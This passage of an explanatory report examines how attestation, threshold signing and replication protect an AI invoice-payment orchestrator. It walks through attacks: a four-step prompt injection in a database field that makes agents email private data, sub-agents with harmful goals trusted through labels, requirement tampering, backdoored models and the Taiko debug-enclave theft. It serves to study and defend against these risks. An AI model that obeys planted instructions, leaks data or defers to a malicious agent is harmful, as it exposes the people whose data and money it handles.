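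Proof of location gives the customer a signed statement that the machine is in a particular provider's data center. The Ritual engineer's post compares what the main providers offered in early 2026:

- **Microsoft Azure** signs a certificate showing that a confidential virtual machine is running in Azure. But the TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, and the customer has to rely on that layer to measure the guest operating system.
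- **Amazon's Nitro Enclaves** produce a report that Amazon itself signs, so a valid report also shows that the enclave is running at Amazon. Nitro does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access.
- **Google Cloud** had no such signature for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines, though work on one was reportedly under way. Google publishes its firmware, so someone could run it on a server in a basement and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data center.

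Intel has published Platform Ownership Endorsement, a standard way for any hosting company to sign such statements, but had not released the tools when the engineer wrote. No equivalent existed for AMD. Several blockchain projects support Proof of Cloud, in which people verify in person that a provider controls particular machines. The method does not depend on the provider's own signature, but checking processors one at a time is slow.

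All these methods work best against an attacker outside the data center. They do not stop a dishonest provider, which can sign a truthful statement that the server is in its building and then attach an interposer to it. The company depends on the provider's internal controls to prevent this.

Those controls are substantial at the largest providers. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security at Google's data centers, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve many people and be hard to hide. But one insider with brief access might be enough. The engineer also warns that a government could compel a provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. The company can't inspect any of this, so it again has to trust the provider, though less than it would on an ordinary server, where an administrator could copy the bank key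 from memory without physical access to the machine.

Blockchain networks reached much the same conclusion. Many had allowed any machine with a valid attestation report to join. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterward. Meta said it has additional protections around its use of SEV-SNP for WhatsApp that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. A company could also require reports from several makers' hardware, so that one stolen key would not be enough to pass attestation.

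### Newer memory protection

Intel recommends a mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory, available on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. This mode adds protection against attacks such as Battering RAM, which depend on redirecting memory accesses. Intel does not claim that the mode stops an attacker who only watches the memory bus. The integrity check detects altered data but does not hide repeated ciphertexts, so it is unlikely to prevent WireTap or TEE.fail.

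A lasting solution would need to encrypt a value differently each time the processor writes it, as the older SGX did, but for a terabyte of memory or more. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on this and expect physical attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Even if a future processor solves the problem, a verifier would have to reject reports from all older processors to benefit fully.

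### The Taiko theft

On June 22, 2026, an attacker stole about $1.7 million from Taiko, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and then settles them on Ethereum. Taiko's bridge, which holds users' funds on Ethereum, released money when an approved program in an SGX enclave signed a proof that a withdrawal was valid. The Defiant's *Taiko Bridge Drained $1.7M After SGX Signing Key Left Exposed on GitHub* reports that someone had accidentally put a private signing key in one of Taiko's public code repositories. After the theft, Taiko stopped producing blocks and urged all users to withdraw.

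The leaked key was a software-signing key, not an attestation key. A developer uses a software-signing key to sign an enclave before it starts, and the key determines MRSIGNER, the identity of the enclave's signer.

| | Software-signing key | Attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The software's developer | Protected software on the platform |
| What a thief can do | Start an enclave under the developer's name on genuine hardware | Sign a report for software that is not in a TEE |
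| How to recover | Use a new key and stop accepting the old signer | Revoke the platform's certificate, if anyone discovers the theft |

*~$4.1M Lost* (2026), by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, explains how the attacker used the signing key. SGX has a debugging mode that lets the host read and change an enclave's memory. The developer's signature covers the enclave's settings, and the processor checks that signature at startup. With the leaked key, the attacker could sign Taiko's own approved program with debugging allowed. MRENCLAVE, the measurement of the program's code, did not change because the code was the same. MRSIGNER matched because the attacker had used Taiko's key.

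The attacker then submitted a genuine attestation report to Taiko's verifier, a program running on Ethereum. The report correctly showed that debugging was on, but the verifier did not check that field and registered the enclave as approved. The attacker read the enclave's private key from its unprotected memory, used it to sign proofs of transactions that never happened, and withdrew the money.

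BlockSec concludes that the theft required both the leaked key and the missing check. The hardware worked as Intel designed it, and the attack didn't require physical access to a server's memory bus. Rejecting enclaves in debugging mode would have stopped the attack on Taiko, even though the signing key was public. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it compared only the measurement and the signer before releasing its bank key.

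## What correctly attested software can still do wrong

Taiko's verifier ignored a warning in a genuine report. Suppose the invoice company's verifier checks every field, its hardware is sound, and nobody has stolen a key. The orchestrator is then running exactly the code the company approved, and the operator cannot read its memory or change its decisions. The orchestrator can still pay the wrong account, because much of what determines a payment comes from outside the TEE.

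### One invoice crossing the trust boundary

The trust boundary separates what an attestation report covers from what it does not. In Forough and colleagues' sketch of a single agent, one TEE holds the agent, its local memory, its credentials and the code that checks its tool calls. Document stores, external storage and the tools themselves lie outside the boundary or only partly within it.

The invoice reaches the company through a mailbox provider, and anyone who knows the company's email address could have sent it. The orchestrator needs a language model to read it. If the company uses an outside provider's model, the invoice's text leaves the TEE, and the answer comes back without proof of which model produced it. The encrypted connection shows only that the answer came from the provider's server.

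In the guardrail system built by Jin and colleagues, attestation covers the program but not the models it calls. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API, and the model that classified text as safe or unsafe also ran elsewhere. The measured program specifies which services it calls and can refuse to connect to an impostor, but the verifier must decide whether to trust those services. The proof therefore shows that the program requested a classification and applied the stated rules to the reply, but not which weights the external service used.

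Next, the matching agent looks up the purchase order and the delivery note, and the account agent consults the supplier register. These records are in ordinary databases. The orchestrator can check that it is connected to the company's own register, but not that a clerk typed the right account number. If the sub-agents run on other machines, the orchestrator also has to check an attestation report from each one.

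Finally, the orchestrator sends the payment order to the bank, and the TEE has no further control over the money.

The boundary also excludes any unmeasured plug-in that the orchestrator loaded after launch, even though the plug-in runs inside the TEE.

### What TEEs do not solve

Forough and colleagues list several problems that remain even when a TEE works as designed. Besides side channels, there are five.

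Correctly attested software can still pursue an unsafe goal. If a company tells its orchestrator to pay every invoice within an hour to earn early-payment discounts, the orchestrator may pay before the delivery note arrives. The TEE will protect that behavior like any other. Attestation can show which code and model are running, but not whether their goals are sensible.

Inputs can also be misleading even when the orchestrator has verified who sent them. For example, a genuine account-checking service might correctly report that an account exists but not that it belongs to a fraudster.

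Someone may also have corrupted the software before anyone measured it. Suppose an attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model approves any invoice containing a particular phrase. The company downloads the model and adds its hash to the list of approved values. Every later check succeeds because the orchestrator is running the same corrupted model. Forough and colleagues recommend reproducible builds and records of how a model was trained. A reproducible build links a program to source code that people can read, but reviewers have no comparably reliable way to find a hidden trigger in a model's weights.

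A TEE does not guarantee availability either. The operator can switch the machine off, or delay the attestation service so that the orchestrator never receives the bank key. TEEs also add points of failure, because the orchestrator now depends on that service and may run out of protected memory.

The last problem is that a TEE cannot protect data that has left it. Once the orchestrator emails a payment summary to an accountant, the summary's security depends on how secure the accountant's mailbox is.

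The survey argues that these limits matter more for agents than for ordinary cloud services, because the text a model reads influences which tools it calls. An attacker can redirect the agent with a sentence in a document, without stealing a password or breaking a signature.

Delegation makes this worse, because an orchestrator often passes on the user's wishes in plain English, which each agent may misread or change. Attesting every agent shows which code ran at each step, but according to Forough and colleagues, no standard mechanism yet proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorized.

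### A safety filter that runs but misses

Jin and colleagues designed their system for users who do not trust an agent's developer to run the advertised safety filter. The system detected every alteration in their tests, but detecting alterations does not show how well the filter works.

Their content filter was Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, which they tested on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples. Its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of the texts it flagged were safe. They also tested Loki, a tool that checks an agent's claims by searching the web. Loki caught 81% of false answers but recognized only 61% of true ones as true.

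A valid proof could accompany an unsafe answer that the filter missed. The developer could also cause such misses deliberately. Users must be able to inspect the filter's code to know what the measurement stands for, so the developer can also read it and test harmful answers on a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof with false advice. They warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety.

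One recommendation is that users ask for filters that researchers have tested widely. That would help, but a good average score might not carry over to a particular job. If a vendor proved that its orchestrator ran a fraud filter on every invoice, a company using it would still need to know how often the filter catches fraud in invoices like its own.

The proof makes the system slower and more expensive to run. Jin and colleagues measured an average added delay of 34%, with individual results between 25% and 38%. The content filter, for example, took 547 milliseconds in the enclave and 421 outside it. Producing each report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because a Nitro Enclave keeps the whole system in memory. Response times varied widely between requests,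 so the averages are only rough.

### Leaking data through an orchestrator

A company can try to protect sensitive data by letting only certain employees see it. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker without access could get the data through an orchestrator that works for someone who has access.

The orchestrator directed two sub-agents. A database agent turned questions into queries, and a notification agent sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table of their Social Security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when a privileged employee was using the system.

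The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker put hidden instructions in a text field of the public table.
2. A privileged employee asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, and the database agent read the instructions along with the answer.
3. The database agent retrieved the Social Security numbers and told the orchestrator to send them to the attacker's address.
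4. The orchestrator passed this on to the notification agent, which sent the email.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten such attacks, each in two versions, one in which the attacker knew the layout of the database and one in which the attacker did not. They tested each version with five questions and three sizes of database, and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address.

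| Model | Queries per leak, layout known | Queries per leak, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The ranges cover the three database sizes. Hiding the layout made the attack less frequent but did not stop it.

Claude Sonnet 4 was less secure in other setups. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the sub-agents, data leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The database agent had paraphrased the malicious instruction, so the request Claude saw no longer looked suspicious. In another variant, where the attack told the agents to copy the private data into the public table instead of emailing it, Claude leaked data about once in every 78 to 500 queries. The researchers suggest that its training may have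 made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular, but they did not test this.

Naik and colleagues calculate that even one leak in 500 queries could expose a 100-person company's data within five days, which works out to one exposed query per employee per day. A real attacker would first have to get the text into the database and wait for a privileged user to come across it. The attack also often spoiled the answer to the employee's question, so someone might notice. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without an attack but only 62% to 78% with one. All five models date from 2025, and the results do not show how newer ones would perform. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand, though, and an attacker who refined them against a particular model might do better.

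The invoice company could face the same attack if suppliers can fill in a notes field in its supplier register. When an accountant asks about one supplier, the account agent could read a note containing hidden instructions to send out every supplier's bank details.

### Trusting a sub-agent's label

An orchestrator may choose among sub-agents partly by their names and descriptions. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels can put a harmful sub-agent in charge.

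The researchers built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios, such as using an installed cleanup tool whose script deletes more than it should. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to delegate to one or more of four sub-agents. Three had no harmful instructions. The fourth had a private goal of ignoring the risk, carrying out the attack or gaining more control. In most tasks, the orchestrator saw a label for each sub-agent showing its model, whether it was a top-tier or cheaper model, or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. Some labels were false.

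The researchers tested eight models with three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and sub-agents. They obtained 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations. Another language model scored the results, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

Labels seemed to strongly affect which sub-agents the orchestrator consulted. In the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, the orchestrator obtained the harmful sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The effect on actions was smaller. The harmful response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

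Mao and colleagues attribute these differences to the labels, but the design makes that hard to establish. They used four line-ups of models as sub-agents. Within each scenario, every combination of label type, private goal and number of consultations appeared only once, with a single line-up. In the paper's examples, the line-up changes together with the label, so some of the difference could come from the models behind the labels.

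The orchestrators also still followed the harmful sub-agent in 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it, averaged over the 16 systems, with a range of 48% to 100%. This figure excludes runs without a contradiction. It seems to describe a fairly small group, since the paper's count of failure types lists 760 runs in which a sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total.

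Asking more sub-agents helped only partly. When the orchestrator consulted all four and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. The risk reached the final result in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its choice before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it corrected its choice afterward. The invoice company should therefore settle any disagreement between its sub-agents before it sends a payment.

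Mao and colleagues also tried three defenses with one model, Minimax-M3, one of which was to confirm to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine. The average harm score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 17.6 to 24.1 with one harness and from 20.6 to 23.4 with another. With the third it rose from 16.7 to 16.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers' explanation is that a confirmed label makes a harmful sub-agent more believable.

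Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, so Mao and colleagues call it the most consistent defense. However, the harm score still rose slightly with two of the three harnesses. The third defense, checking before acting, made little difference to the harm score and more than doubled the time per task with OpenCode.

Companies can keep attesting their sub-agents, but these results suggest that ordinary code should check the report and decide whether to admit a sub-agent, and that the model does not need to be told that it passed. A model given the word "attested" beside a sub-agent's name may treat that label as a reason to accept the sub-agent's output.

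### Signing the wrong requirement

A user's instructions can also change as they pass from one agent to another. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether signing the instructions protects them.

In their system, an orchestrator reads a request and lists its requirements. Two sub-agents each propose part of the decision, and a model called the merger combines the proposals. The researchers compared several ways of passing on the requirements. A structured list only states them. A manifest pairs each one with an exact quotation from the request and a rule that a program can check, such as "amount is at most 5,000". Ordinary code discards any quotation that does not appear in the request. After the merger decides, the code tests the decision against every rule and abandons it if it still fails after one correction. In the signed version, the code also signs the manifest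 so that later agents can detect changes.

The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements. The model was Qwen3-8B, and each figure covers 48 tasks.

| Condition | Structured list | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A model shortens the message on the way | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
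| An attacker alters a requirement on the way | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| A tool returns a false "revision" of a requirement | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A tool tells the merger that a requirement is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| An attacker adds a line before signing | 79.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

Across the three attacks that came after signing, signed manifests reduced unsafe decisions from 69.4% to 9.0%, a difference of 60.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 51.4 to 69.4). Signing itself helped only when someone altered a requirement in transit. In the other two attacks, the unsigned manifest did equally well because the final check by ordinary code provided the protection.

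Chen and colleagues point out that the 0% result follows from how digital signatures work and is not a discovery. The system also refused to act in 97.9% of the altered tasks and completed none of them correctly. An attacker who could alter messages could therefore stop the work altogether. Even without an attack, the system completed only 43.8% of tasks correctly with either a signed manifest or a structured list.

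A signature cannot protect the text that the orchestrator reads, as the last row of the table shows. The attacker added one line to that text, such as a sentence withdrawing a requirement. The filter for false quotations did not help, because the attacker's sentence was now part of the request. The orchestrator produced a wrong manifest, and the code signed it. Every unsafe decision in the signed version of this test came from a manifest that was wrong before it was signed.

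Two other models did worse under this attack. The rate of unsafe decisions with signed manifests rose from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct manifest instead of letting the orchestrator write one, it made no unsafe decisions in any of the first five conditions.

Chen and colleagues then designed additional checks for the manifest. One looks for words such as "must" in the request and refuses to sign if the manifest leaves out the sentence containing them. In a replay of the recorded runs, the checks blocked every unsafe decision caused by an added line. They also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. The researchers had taken some of the word lists from the attacks, so they describe the results as a best case.

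All three models are small, and none is a company's flagship. The tasks were artificial, with three settings and two requirements each. Manifests may help less with stronger models. Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 2.8% of tasks with a structured list but in 11.1% with a signed manifest, because the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly.

### Which failures attestation would detect

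None of the last three experiments tested whether a hardware report would expose the failure, but the answer follows from what a report contains.

| Failure | Would attestation detect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removes or edits the safety filter | Yes | The measurement changes |
| The filter misses unsafe text | No | The approved filter ran and made a mistake |
| Hidden instructions in a database cause a leak | No | The instructions are data, and the measured software stays the same |
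| A sub-agent appears under another model's name | Only if code compares the name with the model's measurement | Anyone who controls the description can change a name |
| A sub-agent has a harmful goal | Only if the goal is in a measured prompt | A goal from a web page or email does not change the measurement |
| Someone alters a requirement between agents | No, but a signature or authenticated channel would | Attestation can show which software holds the signing key |
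| The orchestrator extracts the wrong requirement | No | The approved software produced it |

The company knows what measurement to expect from a program or a model because it approved that exact version beforehand. It has no expected measurement for an invoice that hasn't arrived yet. The orchestrator could hash each invoice and include the hash in a report, as Omega does with its inputs, but that would only help an investigator find out later which invoice had led to a payment.

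Attestation can also narrow down the cause of a loss. If money goes missing and the reports are valid, the company can largely rule out an altered orchestrator and look for a malicious document, a wrong record or a bad rule instead.

### A payment that the policy permits

Defenders of attested orchestrators can reply that the model does not have to be reliable if ordinary code controls what it can do. Omega's policy engine is code of this kind, and the operator cannot remove it without changing the measurement.

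The experiments partly support this reply. In *OMNI-LEAK*, a rule allowing emails only to company addresses would have blocked the main attack, whatever the agents believed. Stopping them from copying private data into the public table would have required a separate rule. Chen and colleagues also found that code caught more bad decisions than a language model given the same information. In 61 cases where the merger's first decision broke a requirement, the code flagged 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The code missed the rest because the rules in the manifest were wrong or incomplete.

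A policy engine has the same weakness. Suppose the invoice company's policy allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register and requires a person's approval above $5,000. A fraudster has broken into the mailbox of Acme, one of the company's suppliers:

1. The fraudster writes from Acme's real address to say that it has changed banks. A clerk enters the new account number in the register.
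2. Acme delivers an order worth $4,800. The fraudster sends an invoice for it before Acme does, giving the new account.
3. The matching agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note and correctly reports a match.
4. The account agent finds the same account number in the register and also reports a match.
5. The policy engine confirms that the account is in the register and that the sum is below the limit. It allows the payment.

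The only error is in the register. The attestation report is valid, every agent has done its job, and the invoice contains no hidden instructions. A smarter model might flag the change of bank as suspicious, but the policy doesn't require it to.

The engine did limit the loss, because the fraudster could not have taken $80,000 in one payment without a person's approval. Because the company knows that the attested orchestrator enforces this policy, it can estimate how much a fraudster could take. The estimate has to include repeated payments, since twenty invoices of $4,800 would each be below the limit but would cost $96,000 in total.

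The company could reduce this risk by capping the daily total paid to each supplier and requiring a person to approve the first payment to any changed account. The cap would work even if nobody suspected fraud. The approval would help only if the person checked something the fraudster did not control, so they would need to call Acme on a telephone number that the company had on file before the change. Comparing the invoice with the register would show them the same match that the account agent saw, and the fraudster would answer any reply to Acme's email.

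## Dividing the orchestrator's authority among several parties

The fraudster who impersonated Acme needed only one wrong entry in the supplier register. A stolen attestation key or one serious bug in the orchestrator could also let an attacker take the money, because an attested orchestrator can still make payments on its own.

The company could instead require several parties to agree before any money moves. An attested orchestrator usually depends on one program, one chip maker and often one cloud operator, and the failure of any of them can be enough to cause harm. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) points out that the certificates behind a TDX report lead back to Intel's certificate authority, and those behind an SEV-SNP report to AMD's. A company that accepts only Intel's reports has no protection if Intel's authority certifies a fake. If each payment also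 needs approval from an AMD machine at another provider, one false certificate is not enough to release the money.

"Multi-party orchestration" is a convenient label for such arrangements, not an established term. IBM's *What is AI agent orchestration?* is about coordinating specialized agents, which one company can do alone. Researchers who propose dividing authority use other terms, such as threshold authorization, Byzantine-robust coordination or separation of power.

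### Many suppliers, one decision-maker

A system can involve many parties without dividing authority among them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which, like Omega, measures components from different parties inside one confidential virtual machine. A bug in the platform software alone could still cause a bad payment.

Mutual attestation has the same limit. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) explains that it lets both ends of a connection verify each other, such as a sensor and the server receiving its data. This is hard for two enclaves that need to recognize each other's code, because if each program contains the other's expected hash, changing one hash changes the other. *MAGE* (2020) solves this for groups of SGX enclaves by letting each one derive the others' measurements while it runs, without a trusted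 third party. The invoice company's orchestrator and sub-agents could check one another this way, but the orchestrator could still pay without asking the sub-agents.

### Threshold approval

Under threshold approval, an action goes ahead only if at least *t* of *n* designated parties sign it. Suppose the company names three: the orchestrator, a checking program at a different cloud provider, and a clerk in the finance department. Any two can approve a payment.

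1. The orchestrator writes a payment order containing the invoice number, the account, the amount and an expiry time, and signs it.
2. The checking program compares the order with its own copies of the purchase order and the supplier register. If they match, it signs too.
3. If the checking program refuses or doesn't answer, the clerk can examine the order and sign instead.
4. The bank confirms that two different parties signed the same order, that the order has not expired and that it has not already paid it. It then sends the money.

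The bank has to count the signatures itself. If the orchestrator held an ordinary bank key and was only instructed to collect a second signature, an attacker who took over the orchestrator could skip that step. *Mandato* (2026) similarly objects that in current agent systems, the same code decides on an action and carries it out. It proposes putting the agent's authority in a signed document, called a mandate, and enforcing the mandate at a point the agent cannot bypass.

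If the bank accepts signed orders from only one key, the company can use a threshold signature. Each party holds a share of the key, and any two can together produce an ordinary signature without either ever holding the whole key.

The signers don't need equal power. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) gives this rule for releasing a payment when an AI assistant has ordered work on a person's behalf:

`release = assistant AND (underwriter OR human)`

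The underwriter approves insurance cover for the job. The paper calls this a two-of-three rule, but the assistant has a veto because the underwriter and the human cannot release the money without it. Each signature covers a hash of the agreement, and the system pays only if the request is consistent with the agreement's terms, such as the amount and destination.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures such rules by their "authority cut", the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid approval for a false claim. The authority cut is one if any signer can approve alone, and two if two of three signers must approve. The measure assumes that each signer controls its own credentials and that honest signers never approve unsupported false claims. If two of the invoice company's three signers shared a password, an attacker who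 stole it could get a false claim approved.

### How language models treated signed approvals

Zhu and colleagues tested language models on simulated tasks of this kind, such as paying a $100 expense claim. The model saw a message saying the expense had been approved, but could not see the official record. Each task came in two versions that looked identical to the model, with the message true in one and false in the other.

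When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool checked each proof with ordinary code and carried out none of these requests. The researchers acknowledge that the tool refused because it was designed to, but the results show that these models could not be relied on to reject invalid proofs themselves.

A false claim could pass if enough compromised signers approved it, since the tool can verify signatures but not facts. The main test of this used only Llama, because Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron had failed behavioral checks the researchers set in advance.

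Signs of authority also affected the models. In an earlier experiment, telling Claude and Nemotron that an authenticated source had delegated authority made them 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the action when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true. In a later experiment, the models saw only a verified identity and showed no such increase, and Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to 0%. The effect seems to depend on the model and the wording, so a language model that acts as an approver should probably decide before it learns who else has signed.

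It should also see the original claim. Changing a message's route between agents made no large difference in any of 27 comparisons when the final message stayed the same, but the results varied widely between models when agents along the way could rewrite the message.

### Replicated orchestrators

The company could also run several complete orchestrators and compare their decisions:

1. Each replica receives the same invoice and reads it separately.
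2. Each one proposes an action and signs its proposal.
3. Ordinary code compares the proposals. If at least two of three match, it carries out that action once.
4. If no two match, it asks a person.

Each replica works out its own answer, whereas an approver reacts to someone else's proposal and may go along with a mistake.

Engineers have long replicated ordinary programs to tolerate failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites the standard results that a group needs 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement if *f* of them may be malicious, but only 2*f* + 1 if the faulty ones just crash. The larger number is necessary partly because a malicious member can send conflicting messages to other members. The paper treats a language model's errors like crashes and uses a majority vote among 2*f* + 1 agents. Three replicas can also outvote one malicious replica if they all receive the same invoice and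 a trusted recipient, such as the bank, counts their signed votes.

Comparing the outputs of replicas is harder when the replicas are language models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that classical methods assume deterministic programs, so that any difference between two copies' outputs reveals a fault. Two uncompromised replicas of a language model might write "Pay Acme $4,800" and "Transfer 4,800 dollars to Acme", which a program comparing the text would report as a disagreement. Another model could judge whether the sentences mean the same thing, but an attacker might manipulate that model too.

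The replicas should therefore vote on structured actions. In the design that *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and fills in parameters of specified types. Ordinary code decides whether to allow the action, and a separate adapter turns it into a real request to the tool. For the invoice company, a proposal might look like this:

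```
action:       transfer
invoice:      20417
account:      000123456
amount_cents: 480000
```

Two replicas agree if all four fields are identical. Each can explain its reasoning in another field that doesn't count toward the vote. For emails to suppliers, the replicas could choose among approved templates instead of writing their own text.

Letting the models talk until they agree is less reliable. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent was malicious or had a reason to prefer any number, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

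Groups of Qwen3-14B agents reached agreement 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The larger model's rate was 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention that malicious agents might be present and 59.1% when it did. Adding real malicious agents lowered the rate further, though groups that failed usually ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number. Both models are small and belong to one family, so stronger models may do better. A program that counts structured votes avoids the problem because the replicas don't have to persuade one another.

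Some systems have one agent lead while the others vote on its answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) warns that several malicious leaders in a row can cause long delays, and that a majority may accept a poor answer when better ones exist. In its own system, DecentLLMs, separate agents score the answers. The system combines the scores in a way that tolerates false ones as long as most scorers are honest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes another scheme for relying on each agent's stated confidence, since a malicious agent can claim to be certain.

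### Re-execution

Other machines can also check a result by repeating the computation. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, in which either a committee repeats every computation or the system accepts a result unless someone disputes it. These methods work only if most of the committee is honest or if cheating would cost more than it gains. The company would also have to hold each payment until the dispute period ended.

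If the orchestrator uses an outside provider's model, a committee may get a different answer when it repeats the request. For such calls, Grigor and colleagues prefer a notarized transcript of the encrypted connection, which shows others what the provider sent without requiring them to trust the machine that made the call. In their tests, a notarized call typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The machine's operator can still withhold or delay the answer.

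### Secure multi-party computation

Replication gives every orchestrator a full copy of each invoice, so there are more places from which it could leak. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate a result together although none of them sees the whole input. A simple version with three parties works like this:

1. The company splits a secret number into three random-looking pieces and gives one to each party. It could split an amount of 4,800 into 7,391, 2,046 and 5,363. These add up to 14,800, and the parties ignore everything above the last four digits.
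2. To add two secret amounts, each party adds the pieces it holds. The results are pieces of the total.
3. To multiply or compare secret amounts, the parties have to exchange further messages, which they disguise with random numbers.
4. At the end, they combine their pieces of the answer and reveal only that, for example "below the limit".

A real system would use much larger numbers. Even two of the parties together cannot work out the amount from their pieces.

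Cryptographic methods are very slow for a language model, which performs billions of multiplications for each word. Forough and colleagues give an overhead of roughly 100 to 10,000 times for these methods. An answer that normally takes two seconds would then take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. The papers they cite for this range date from 2021 and 2022, and later methods may be faster.

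MPC is more practical for small, fixed calculations, such as threshold signing and perhaps comparing a payment with a limit, while the language model runs in a TEE. MPC hides the input but does not improve the decision, so parties that apply a bad rule to a hidden invoice will still approve a bad payment.

### A two-of-three example

Suppose the company requires approval from two of three parties, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of them in a given year. All the figures here are illustrative. If the three events are independent, the chance that the attacker compromises at least two parties is:

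`3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725`

That is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single orchestrator.

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes all three parties at once, such as a bug in code they share. The total becomes:

`0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.027`

The risk is nearly four times as high as before, and about three-quarters of it comes from the shared flaw.

| Arrangement | Risk without a shared flaw | Risk with a 2% chance of a shared flaw | Risk with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
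|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator | 5% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

With a 2% chance of a shared flaw, moving from two of three parties to three of five reduces the risk from 2.7% to 2.1%. Keeping two of three and halving the chance of a shared flaw to 1% reduces the risk to 1.7%. Adding parties can't bring the risk below 2% while the chance of a shared flaw remains 2%.

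The company should therefore pay more attention to how much the parties differ than to how many there are. Three replicas on Intel servers at one provider, with the same code and the same model, could all be compromised by one firmware flaw, one dishonest employee or one software bug. Using chips from two makers protects against a flaw in only one maker's chips, although the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD. Separate operators make it harder for one insider to reach every machine. If different teams write the code and the replicas use models from different developers, a single bug or hidden trigger is less likely to affect every replica.

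Different models will disagree more often about honest invoices, and a person will have to settle those cases. The company also cannot calculate its real risk this way, because there seems to be no published measurement of how often orchestrators fail together.

### Combining Intel and AMD

Parties on different hardware need a way to check one another's attestation reports. *CCxTrust* (2024) notes that each hardware maker has its own trust model and that inconsistent standards make it hard to provide uniform assurance across several clouds.

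Praneeth Kamalaksha Patil's CrossGuard architecture (2026) is meant to solve this problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that CrossGuard lets Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines attest to each other without shared trust infrastructure, and that it records attestations on a blockchain to link each agent's identity to its TEE. CrossGuard's claims need independent confirmation, because *AI Identity* gives no test results for it and cautions that the journal that published it is unrelated to the former Elsevier journal of the same name.

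*TrustMee* (2026) presents a working implementation of a related idea, a system that verifies reports from both TDX and SEV-SNP. Each TEE supplies the code for checking its own evidence, so the verifier needs no changes when a new type of hardware appears. The verifier must still decide whose checking code to accept, because a dishonest machine could supply code that approves anything.

CrossGuard and TrustMee would help a company set up an approval rule that uses both makers' chips. Mutual attestation alone does not require the two machines to agree on a payment.

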